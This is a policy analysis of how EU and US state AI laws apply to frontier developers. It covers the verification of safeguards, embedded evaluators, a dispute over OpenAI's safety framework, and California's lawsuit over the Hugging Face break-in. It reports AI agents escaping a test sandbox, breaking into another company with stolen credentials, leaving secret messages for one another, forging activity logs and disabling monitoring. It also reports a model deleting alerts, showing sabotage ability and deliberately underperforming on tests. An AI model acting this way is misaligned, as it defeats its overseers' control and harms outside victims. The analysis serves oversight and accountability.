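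The Commission has since turned to two incidents in the summer, when AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of tests and hacked other organisations. On 11 September its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that developers should "get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that this was the first time the Commission had publicly raised a possible recall over specific incidents.

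*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported in October that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Both had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could open that month or in January. The Commission replied that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Four months after gaining its powers, the Commission had not opened a formal case against either company.

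If it does open one, the companies will probably rely on the Act's exemption for research and testing before a model goes on the market. Lawyers have argued that the exemption covers both incidents. The Commission's best reply may be that Article 55 covers risks from "the development" of a model as well as from its sale and use. This dispute matters much less for misuse by customers, who get access only after the company has put the model on the market.

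## Who checks what the companies write?

Officials in Brussels and Sacramento work mainly from documents that developers write. Suppose Larch, the hypothetical company, states in its framework that a classifier screens every biology request and stops attempts to get help with a pathogen. An official would learn from this what Larch intends to do. To find out whether the classifier works, the official would need access to the system on Larch's computers, attackers skilled enough to test it, and a biologist who can judge whether an answer that got through would have helped anyone. The official would also have to keep the results secret, because describing a successful attack would teach others to repeat it.

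### What an outsider could verify

Each claim about misuse needs its own kind of check:

| Claim in a framework | How an outsider could check it | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier blocks attacks | Skilled attackers try to get round it, and biologists grade whatever gets through | Accounts exempt from suspension, and a version of the model without safeguards |
| The classifier covers every product | Sample the traffic, and send test phrases through each product | Complete logs and a list of exempt customers |
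| Staff act on flagged accounts | Pick flagged accounts at random and trace what staff did | Customer records |
| Thieves cannot copy the weights | Security testers try to move a large dummy file out | Internal networks, premises and staff |
| The model is below a threshold | Repeat the company's tests with outside experts | A version of the model without safeguards |

The success rate of attacks is the most important of these figures and probably the hardest to confirm. A tester who makes *n* independent attempts and never succeeds can be 95% confident only that the true success rate is below about 3/*n*. Cunningham and colleagues reported one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts on Anthropic's best design, or about five per million. An outsider would need about 600,000 failed attempts to confirm a rate that low. Because the reported rate is based on a single vulnerability, the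 true rate could plausibly be five times as high, which would put it above the rate they measured for the older design.

Real attacks are not independent either. An attacker who finds one good trick can reuse it many times, so a few skilled people working for a month may learn more than a program that sends a million clumsy prompts. A test that finds no weaknesses therefore means little unless the tester is known to be good.

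Coverage is much easier to check. If 1% of Larch's traffic skipped the classifier, a random sample of 300 exchanges would have a 95% chance of including at least one that skipped it. But the sample has to come from complete logs, including traffic sold through other companies' cloud services and traffic from any customers Larch has exempted. Since Larch keeps the logs, a careful checker would also send harmless phrases that should trigger the classifier through each product and see whether they do.

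Checks also go out of date. Anthropic retrained Fable 5's biology classifier in August 2026, so any July test covered an earlier version. The yearly audits that Illinois will require from 2028 may miss several such changes.

### Staff, money and skill

California's Office of Emergency Services receives the incident reports and risk summaries that SB 53 requires. It is a disaster agency, but it has begun to hire people who know AI, including Michael Chen, who helped write the Carnegie report *Trust but Verify* while at Oxford. More staff would be of limited help because SB 53 does not expressly let the office demand the full assessment behind a summary. Unlike the New York and Illinois laws, SB 53 also does not charge developers for the cost of oversight, so this work must compete with everything else in the state budget.

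The attorney general, Rob Bonta, has stronger tools, because he can demand documents and hire experts once he opens an investigation. But he needs a reason to open one. He sued OpenAI in November over attacks by its agents that had already made the news, but a weak biology filter may go unnoticed until someone has used the model to hurt people.

California has assigned the approval of outside checkers to a third body, the Government Operations Agency. The agency oversees thirteen state entities, whose work includes purchasing and information technology projects (GovOps 2026). This experience is useful for running a licensing scheme, but it does not equip the agency to judge whether an applicant can test a classifier.

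The EU's AI Office has more power and, with 36 people in its evaluation unit, probably more technical skill. It can test models itself, but thorough tests are slow and companies release new models often. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most risks, and Anthropic alone released Fable 5 in June 2026 and Fable 5.1 by September. The office will therefore depend heavily on the companies' own reports.

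The Code helps by requiring companies to include at least five random samples of questions and answers from each test. Five samples are more likely to reveal a crude mistake than a subtle one. If testers had left the safeguards on and the model refused half the questions, at least one refusal would appear in the samples 97% of the time. If graders had wrongly marked one answer in ten as harmless, such an answer would appear only 41% of the time.

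Governments also compete with the companies for staff. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-wrote *Trust but Verify*, now works for Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who advised on the paper, has moved to OpenAI.

### California's voluntary verifiers

An earlier version of SB 53 would have required independent audits starting in 2030, but legislators removed the requirement to address opponents' concerns, according to a California Assembly analysis. In September 2026, Newsom signed two bills that set rules for auditors but do not require developers to hire one.

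SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, lets the state approve "independent verification organizations", which review AI models for safety risks and recommend ways to reduce them. A developer can choose to have one audit it. If someone later sues the developer over harm from its AI, the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" liability, as Moses explains. This gives a company some reason to pay for an audit if it expects lawsuits, but much less if it thinks nobody could trace an attack to its model.

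The value of an audit will depend on what the verifiers look for. A California Assembly analysis of an earlier version of SB 813 described minimum standards, which would have covered compliance with California law, and advanced standards, which would have reflected emerging best practice. The difference is large for misuse safeguards. An auditor who checks only legal compliance would, as in Illinois, pass a cheap filter if Larch's framework promised no more, but one who applies best practice could ask why Larch has nothing better. GovOps has to publish its criteria for verifiers by 1 May 2027, so no company can buy one of these audits yet.

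From 2029, California's AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, will require anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with state law to join a public registry and meet standards for independence and reporting. A 2025 version would also have let the public report an auditor's misconduct to the state, according to a California Senate analysis. The registry could expose a firm that sells lenient audits, but it will open a year after the first Illinois audits begin.

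WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) counts California as the third state with an independent verification law for AI, after Connecticut and Virginia. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, compares the new auditors to financial accounting firms in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. But public companies have to hire an accountant, whereas verification under California's SB 813 is voluntary, so the developers that choose it will probably be those with strong safeguards.

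### The order of 18 September and what followed

Newsom seems to have seen this weakness almost at once. Later in the same month he signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which cited apparent attempts to make bioweapons with AI products as well as the summer's hacks by AI agents. It told GovOps to meet the May deadline for SB 813 and to finish its first tasks under AB 1405 by 1 December 2027. It also asked for recommendations, by 16 November, on four possible changes to state law:

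- placing verifiers inside every large developer to carry out periodic audits;
- requiring independent verification of frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments;
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, which verifiers would test regularly;
- widening the definition of a critical safety incident to include more losses of control.

The second change would most directly address the problem of the unread classifier, because a verifier would have to check Larch's claims before anyone relied on them.

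The state published the recommendations on 18 November, two days after they were due. According to the Governor of California, four outside experts advised on them: Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. Their backgrounds are mostly in law, policy and technology products, and none is a specialist in biological weapons or computer security.

The recommendations cover state baseline standards, compulsory independent testing and who would control the testers. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) reports that the state would license verifiers and could revoke the licence of one that lost its independence or expertise. The state would also consider assigning verifiers to companies instead of letting companies choose them. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had told a state Senate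 hearing in October that evaluators are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies. An evaluator that a company can replace has a reason to be lenient, and assignment by the state would remove most of that reason. Illinois, by contrast, will let developers choose and pay their own auditors.

If the state assigned auditors, it would need officials who can tell a good biology tester from a poor one, and funding for those officials is uncertain. The recommendations include a surcharge on the fees companies pay auditors, but the money would go to CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster, and not to the regulator. Other proposals would shorten the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours and extend whistleblower protection to former employees and contractors. SB 53 leaves out contractors, although they often test safeguards.

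Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December. Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, has promised to move quickly on "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority". Neither would let the state find out before an incident whether a safeguard works.

*Trust but Verify*, published eight days before the state's recommendations, takes a more patient view of the existing law. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment and his co-authors present SB 53 as a way to gather evidence while companies, which have much of the expertise, design their own practices. They recommend that California strengthen the network of organisations able to evaluate models, ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They expect early decisions about how detailed frameworks must be and how officials sort incident reports to shape the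 state's approach for years.

They somewhat overstate SB 53 when they say it empowers government bodies to verify companies' claims. California can read the documents and sue over false ones, but the act does not let officials test a model or send in an auditor. They implicitly concede this in their first recommendation, since the state would not need to build up evaluators if it could already do the checking.

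### Evaluators inside the companies

Some developers have let outsiders in without a law requiring it. In September 2026 Amodei and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said they would welcome outside evaluators inside their companies. An open letter in reply, backed by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the technology behind modern AI, listed conditions for the companies to meet, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026).

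Six METR staff have access similar to that of Anthropic's employees, under an arrangement the company announced on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators*. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The scope may restrict them more than the redactions do, since they cannot report on a safeguard they have no permission to examine.

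Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The comparison fits as regards access, because someone who sees the work every day can notice a filter that staff have switched off. But bank examiners work for the government and the bank cannot dismiss them, while Anthropic has no legal duty to keep METR. *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) questions whether the arrangement will create meaningful oversight. METR also now works inside both companies, so it would lose much of its access to the industry if it fell out with either, which strengthens the soft pressure Saurous described.

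There is a further gap in expertise on mass-casualty misuse. METR is best known for measuring how well AI agents work on their own, Apollo Research for testing whether models deceive people, and Transluce and Goodfire for studying what happens inside models. This work is relevant to loss of control, but testing a virology filter requires biologists, and testing the protection of model weights requires professional penetration testers. The EU's Code requires developers of the riskiest models to seek qualified outside evaluators for CBRN weapons, subject to its exemptions, but neither company's arrangement appears to focus on that risk.

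The evaluators' reports could still make SB 53 easier to enforce. If METR published a finding that Anthropic had skipped a safeguard it had promised in its framework, the attorney general would have evidence he has no other regular way to get under the law. But a developer can avoid producing such evidence by not inviting outside evaluators.

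## What happened when the laws were first tested?

The American record so far comes from California's SB 53, the only one of the three state laws in force during 2026. In February a watchdog group accused OpenAI of ignoring its own safety framework, five weeks after SB 53 made doing so illegal. In July OpenAI's models broke into another company's servers during an internal test, and state officials concluded that OpenAI did not have to report it. In November Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the break-in, but he relied on older laws.

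### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes software, on 5 February 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), it was the first model the company treated as "High" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. A model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for instance by carrying out a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex could do this, but it applied the rating as a precaution because it could not rule the ability out. The model had met the warning thresholds on all three of the company's hacking tests. On one, a set of simulated networks, it passed 80% of the scenarios, compared with 53% for the previous Codex model.

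A High rating triggers safeguards, and OpenAI described in detail those against misuse by customers. It trained the model to refuse requests for harmful attacks, monitored conversations in two stages and tracked each account's risky behaviour over time. Frequent users of the riskier functions had to verify their identity.

The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, complained about a separate set of measures called misalignment safeguards. These guard against the model itself, in case it deceives its operators, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do. As Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported, the group alleged that OpenAI had released the model without them. The two sides disagreed about when the framework requires them:

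| | What triggers the misalignment safeguards |
|---|---|
| The framework, as Nolan describes it | High cybersecurity risk |
| OpenAI's reading | High cybersecurity risk "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently over extended periods |

OpenAI put the extra condition in the system card it published with the model. It told Nolan that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", that the system card was meant to clarify it, and that the company was confident it had complied with SB 53. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, which co-sponsored the bill, found no ambiguity in the documents and thought OpenAI had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* adds that OpenAI announces the safeguards that go with a High rating in the system card's introduction,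 but concedes on page 29 that the measures may not appear to meet the framework's standard.

Even under its own interpretation, OpenAI had complied only if the model lacked long-range autonomy. The company admitted it had no definitive way to measure this and had relied on proxy tests and the judgment of its own experts. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

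The system card contains evidence for both sides. OpenAI wrote that the results on the simulated networks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". In one scenario the model set off alarms, found a key in a log file, used it to delete the alerts and then completed the task. But Irregular, a security company, ran a separate test of multi-stage attacks, and the model solved none of the challenges.

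OpenAI was much more cautious about hacking than about autonomy. It could not rule out a dangerous level of hacking skill, so it applied the safeguards for that level. It could not measure autonomy definitively either, but it concluded that the model did not have enough to matter. Apollo Research had given the model 0.88 out of 1 for its ability to sabotage AI research, up from 0.75 for GPT-5.2. It also found that the model sometimes deliberately underperformed on biology and chemistry questions. Apollo told the model to carry out the sabotage, so the tests measured ability, and the model rarely deceived anyone unprompted. Still, misalignment safeguards are meant to catch sabotage and deliberate underperformance.

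SB 53 clearly applies to this kind of dispute, since it requires large developers to follow their published frameworks. Its good-faith exemption covers misleading statements but not a failure to follow the framework, so an honest misreading might not have protected OpenAI. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the act requires only that a company choose its own plan, communicate honestly about it and follow it.

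Bonta's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, including those on AI safety, but could not confirm or deny any investigation. Nine months later, no case over the allegation had been announced. Bonta filed a complaint against OpenAI in November, and its introduction accuses the company of failing to follow its own internal policies but does not mention GPT-5.3-Codex.

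### The Hugging Face break-in

Hugging Face runs an online platform where people share AI models and datasets. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI switched off its models' usual safety filters to measure accurately how well they could hack, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. They ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only link to the outside was an internal service that fetched software packages.

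The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and used it to move from computer to computer through OpenAI's research network until they reached one connected to the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test they were taking, and broke in using stolen credentials, among other methods. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days and reached five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own test.

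Much of what the public knows about the agents' behaviour comes from an investigation by the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, they found that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. OpenAI let them examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had responded.

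No customer asked for this attack. OpenAI removed the filters for its own test and lost control of the models, so the incident doesn't show whether filters or account checks would stop a customer who wants a weapon. But it does test the reporting rules, because SB 53 uses the same list of reportable incidents for misuse and loss of control. If the list doesn't cover an attack that made headlines, it probably won't cover a customer's quiet attempt to build a pathogen.

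### Why California did not require a report

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that SB 53 is not meant to require a report of every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. The act lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and the facts of the attack fit them as follows.

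Unauthorised access to a model's weights counts only if death or bodily injury results. The agents took over parts of OpenAI's infrastructure, and Bonta alleges that in one attack they gained administrator-level access to critical systems. The clause would not apply even if they had reached the weights, because nobody was hurt.

**Catastrophic harm.** A catastrophic risk must materialise and cause harm. An attack that opened five datasets falls far short of the act's threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

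**Loss of control.** OpenAI lost control of its models, but this clause applies only when the loss of control causes death or bodily injury, and this one caused neither.

The deception clause applies when a model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. It does not require that anyone was harmed, so it was the only clause that could have covered the attack.

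The agents' forged activity logs look like deception of the developer. KQED reads SB 53 as excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion seems narrower. It covers tests designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour itself, whereas OpenAI was testing whether its models could hack. As KQED puts it, OpenAI had told the models to hack but not to leave the building. An official could reasonably have decided that the exclusion did not apply.

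The remaining condition is harder to satisfy. The case for a report is that hundreds of agents had coordinated a real attack without human oversight and covered their tracks, and an unsupervised cyberattack is one of the listed ways a model can create a catastrophic risk. The case against is that the agents were looking for test answers, did limited damage, and had none of the filters that customers' models have. The act sets no numerical threshold for "materially increased". Mission Local's account of the hearing does not record which condition Snow thought was missing.

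Another case may fit the clause better. Early in October, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). If those agents were doing ordinary work, the exclusion for tests would not apply, and the only dispute would be how much the risk had grown. OpenAI may have sent the state a report about these agents, but SB 53 keeps such reports out of public records.

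Lawmakers chose to make the first three clauses narrow. Winshell reported in September 2025, before Newsom signed the act, that they had weakened a provision requiring AI companies to report hacking incidents. New York and Illinois copied the definition, so even if their laws had been in force, they would not clearly have required a report of the attack either.

A duty to report would have made little difference to how soon the state heard about this attack. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July and OpenAI announced its own role on 21 July, well within the 15 days that SB 53 allows. Such a duty would have mattered much more for incidents that no victim made public. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the May hijacking of a German website, which OpenAI had not disclosed. Mission Local notes that SB 53 did not cover that incident either.

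The same gap applies to misuse by customers. In September, Anthropic announced that it had blocked accounts whose work could have supported biological weapons. Nobody had been hurt, as far as is publicly known, and none of the four clauses clearly required Anthropic to tell California. The public learned of the year's most relevant misuse case because Anthropic chose to disclose it.

### Bonta's investigation and lawsuit

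Other states reacted before California took formal action. On 4 August the Iowa Attorney General's *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) criticised OpenAI for failing to confirm that its isolated environment was in fact isolated. Fifteen states joined the demand for answers, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Neither Iowa nor Pennsylvania has a law like SB 53, so the letter relied on the general powers of attorneys general.

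Bonta announced a formal investigation in early September. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a Politico report, lists the laws he said he was watching: consumer protection, antitrust, data security, privacy and civil rights. The list does not include SB 53. He also had leverage from a binding agreement in which OpenAI made security commitments to him when he cleared its restructuring in 2025.

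At the end of September, California Attorney General Rob Bonta said his team was looking "very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, 2026, *Rob Bonta*). He served a subpoena on OpenAI on 30 September. According to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), his department was also monitoring the whole industry's compliance with California laws.

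On 16 November the California Attorney General sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes three main accusations. The first is that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, and missed or ignored signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had escaped. The second is that it misled customers and the public by assuring them that it ran such tests under strict control. The third is that it obstructed the investigation by answering subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages.

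The complaint also contains the best available figures on how many incidents went undisclosed. OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua. At least two-thirds were therefore unknown to the public. Some may have been brief and harmless, but outsiders can't judge how many were serious because, Bonta alleges, OpenAI has refused to give details of the full set.

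OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. He told Boone that since the attack the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that act against instructions. He also said OpenAI had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to. In its report of 26 August, the company had promised more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring.

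Pusateri's point about the rest of the industry has some support. Anthropic and Meta have disclosed incidents of their own, and four advocacy groups had sued five developers on 12 November. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, and alleges that AI agents had also broken into an Australian government health database and sent the Philadelphia police a false report. The groups want a court to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). But even if rivals had the same problem, OpenAI could still have described its own tests misleadingly, as Bonta claims.

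### The laws that Bonta used

Bonta's complaint cites the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the state's public nuisance statute, which protects rights that a whole community shares. Neither its caption nor its introduction mentions SB 53. Two news reports of the suit, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Xinhua, Boone, Johnson, 2026) and *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026), do not mention an SB 53 claim either. SB 53 could still matter, because the Unfair Competition Law's ban on "unlawful" practices lets a plaintiff rely on a breach of another statute.

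The older laws offered Bonta two advantages. The Unfair Competition Law lets him seek court orders, the return of money and the surrender of profits, whereas SB 53's penalty clause provides only for a fine. The Unfair Competition Law also does not limit him to risks of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. SB 53's ban on misleading statements applies to catastrophic risk, so OpenAI could have argued that its assurances about sandboxes concerned a smaller risk.

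The state seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each proven violation. If a court counted one violation for each of about 80 incidents, the two defendants would owe around $400,000 in total, less than SB 53's maximum for a single violation. If it counted each misled customer instead, the total could run to billions of dollars. Any court orders could matter more to OpenAI than a $400,000 penalty, since they might restrict how it tests its next models.

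Barmann reports that Bonta summarised the law at his press conference as "don't build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards". That is close to the duty of care in SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, but SB 53 contains nothing like it. Bonta's office also wrote in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) that the public "should not be forced to bear the cost of protecting themselves" from unsafe experiments. This is the externality argument for regulation, and Bonta is now asking a judge to apply it through nuisance law. It is uncertain whether a court will accept that a company's testing practices amount to a public nuisance, and the question may take years to settle.

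### Weak wording or weak enforcement?

The public record of these cases contains one detailed allegation that a developer broke its framework, one official statement that no incident report was due, and no penalty or lawsuit openly based on SB 53. Outsiders cannot tell how many incident reports developers have filed, because the state keeps them confidential and does not have to start publishing anonymised summaries until January 2027. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". There may also be a confidential investigation into GPT-5.3-Codex.

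Each event raises a different problem:

| Event | Duty under SB 53 | Does the wording cover it? | What the state did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release of GPT-5.3-Codex | Follow the published framework | Yes, if the Midas Project reads the framework correctly | Announced no action |
| Attack on Hugging Face | Report critical safety incidents | Not under three clauses, arguably under the fourth | Decided that no report was due |
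| OpenAI's test controls | Follow the published framework | Only if the framework promised those controls | Sued under older laws |
| OpenAI's public assurances | Avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Arguably | Sued under older laws |

The incident report is missing mostly because the law was poorly drafted. A more determined official could have pressed the deception clause, but the other three clauses don't cover an attack that injured nobody. Nor could an official have required an outside auditor, because the legislature left that requirement out. Fixing these faults will take new legislation, and the state's November recommendations would widen the definition of an incident.

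The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute is different because Bonta already had the power he needed. The act covers the alleged conduct, the main documents were public, and he could have demanded OpenAI's internal tests. But there were good reasons not to bring a case. The act was five weeks old, the framework's meaning was in dispute, no one had been hurt, and losing the first SB 53 case would have shown developers that vague wording protects them. He may also have concluded privately that OpenAI was right. His silence doesn't prove that the state was unwilling to enforce the act, but it gives developers little reason to fear a similar complaint.

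Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026) connected the two cases in July. The misalignment safeguards at issue in February are meant to catch a model that works against its developers' intentions, as the agents later did. The attack came from different models in an internal test, so enforcing the framework in February might not have prevented it. But an inquiry at that time would have made OpenAI explain, months before the attack, which safeguards it thought its framework required and how it measured autonomy.

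Bonta sued less than four months after OpenAI announced the July attack, so his office can move quickly against a large developer. That attack had a victim and worldwide press coverage, while the February allegation depended on a close reading of a company document. If a developer quietly dropped a promised biology filter, the case would look much more like the February one until someone used the model to hurt people.

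## Do the penalties give companies a reason to spend?

A company that quietly dropped a promised biology filter would save money at once, while any penalty would come later and might never come. Economists have a standard way to compare the two. It goes back to 1968, when the economist Gary Becker wrote the article reprinted as *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974). He assumed that people commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from using the same time and resources in another way. A company that cares only about money would therefore pay for safeguards if

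*p* × (*F* + *R*) > *C*

where *C* is the yearly cost of the safeguards, *p* is the chance that someone catches and penalises the company for not having them, *F* is the fine, and *R* is everything else it would lose, such as customers or damages in a lawsuit.

Under the state laws, a company commits an offence only if it breaks its published framework or another disclosure duty. If its framework never promised a biology filter, it can't be fined for not having one. The state penalties can therefore give a company a reason to spend on a safeguard only if it has already promised that safeguard. In the EU, penalties can give every developer of a model with systemic risk a reason to spend, because Article 55 requires them all to mitigate the risk.

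### The fine against the cost

Suppose Alder, a hypothetical company much larger than Larch, has revenue of $50 billion a year and spends $10 billion of it on inference, the computing needed to run its models for customers. Alder promises in its framework to use classifiers, which add 5% to its inference spending, close to the share Amodei gave for some Anthropic models. *C* is therefore $500 million a year.

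California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, so even if Alder were certain to be caught, a court would have to count 500 violations for the fine to match the $500 million cost. Under the $10 million maximum in an earlier draft of SB 53, a court would still have had to count 50. New York's maximum rises to $3 million after the first violation, so a court there would have to count 168. The EU's maximum of 3% of turnover would be $1.5 billion for Alder, which would justify the spending if the chance of paying it were more than one in three.

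The result depends heavily on what the safeguards cost. This table assumes that Alder loses nothing except the fine:

| Alder's safeguards | Yearly cost | Violations needed in California | Violations needed in New York | Chance of the maximum EU fine needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers at 5% of inference spending | $500 million | 500 | 168 | 33% |
| Classifiers at 1% | $100 million | 100 | 34 | 7% |
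| A probe at 0.01% | $1 million | 1 | 1 | 0.07% |
| Classifiers at 1%, plus 2% of sales lost by blocking honest customers | $900 million | 900 | 301 | 60% |

The probe's cost is based on Google DeepMind's figure for its best Gemini probes. If a developer were certain to be fined once in California, the probe would cost less than the fine. But a developer would probably install such a cheap filter without a law, and it might not stop attackers who adapt. The last row is the sales Alder would lose, minus the computing costs it would save by not serving those customers. If over-blocking is now the larger cost of safeguards, even the European fine may be too small to give developers a reason to spend.

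How a court counts violations could matter more than the maximum penalty. SB 53 doesn't settle how to count a violation that continues over time. If a court counted each day, a year without classifiers could cost Alder up to $365 million in California and $1.09 billion in New York. The New York figure alone would justify classifiers at 5% if Alder saw more than a 46% chance of paying it. However, California's penalty must also reflect the severity of the violation, and a judge may hesitate to impose the maximum 365 times for one decision that hurt nobody.

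A fixed maximum fine is also least burdensome for the largest companies. If Larch spent $400 million of its $2 billion revenue on inference, classifiers costing 5% of that spending would cost $20 million, and California would need to find only 20 violations for its fines to match that. The European fine grows with turnover, so the one-in-three threshold is the same for Larch and Alder.

These figures make the fines look stronger than they are, for two reasons. First, Alder would save $500 million every year but pay the fine once. If the European Commission took three years to act, Alder would have saved $1.5 billion, as much as the largest possible fine. Second, 3% is the maximum, so the actual fine could be lower. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission may fine a developer only for an intentional or negligent infringement, so a company that broke the rules despite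 taking care should pay nothing.

The Commission's power to take a model off the market may be a stronger threat. If Alder earned a fifth of its revenue in Europe, three months without European sales would cost it $2.5 billion in revenue, or about $2 billion after subtracting what it saved on computing. Together with the maximum fine, that loss would justify spending $500 million on safeguards even if the chance of incurring both were only one in seven.

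### How likely is a penalty?

Becker noted that people with judicial experience commonly think the chance of conviction affects the number of offences more than the punishment does. Nobody can yet estimate that chance well for AI developers, because California has announced no penalty under SB 53. In February, when the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework, Nolan said the company could owe millions of dollars, an estimate that assumes several violations.

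If Alder thought there was a 2% chance that California would fine it for one violation, its expected fine would be $20,000. Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* (2026) acknowledged that the penalty gives "some enforcement leverage" but argued that real accountability also needs ways to trace harm to particular decisions and enough capacity to impose meaningful consequences. Both would raise *p* in the deterrence condition.

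A 10% chance of the maximum European fine has an expected cost of $150 million for Alder. That is enough to justify classifiers that take 1% of inference spending, but not 5%. For a 10% chance to justify spending $500 million, the fine would have to be $5 billion, a tenth of Alder's revenue. Under Becker's approach, a government could instead hire more investigators to make a fine more likely. That may be cheaper, because the AI Office's evaluation unit is so small.

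### Would customers and investors punish the company?

The other losses, *R*, could in principle be much larger than the fine. The best measurement is in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017), which examined how share prices reacted when UK financial regulators announced penalties between 2001 and 2011. The regulators announced each case only once, after finishing the investigation and setting the fine, and British investors rarely sue over such cases. The fall in share price beyond the fine was therefore a fairly clean measure of lost reputation.

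That fall in share price was on average nearly nine times the size of the fine, but it appeared only when the company had wronged its customers or investors. When the victims did not trade with the company, as with money laundering, the announcement had no effect on the share price. Customers and investors have little reason to change how they deal with a company that has harmed only strangers. A biological attack would mostly kill people who do not trade with the developer, so the market reaction to a missing biology filter may be close to zero. The reputational loss was also smaller for larger firms, which is discouraging because the state laws impose their fullest duties only on companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

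The evidence has limits. Money laundering does diffuse damage, whereas a pathogen traced to a chatbot would be worldwide news, and customers might leave out of disgust or fear of being associated with it. But that reaction would come after the attack. If a regulator found a broken promise and nobody had been hurt, the British cases are probably the better guide. Multiplying AI fines by nine to estimate the loss of reputation would also be wrong, because Armour and colleagues found no relationship between that loss and the size of the fine.

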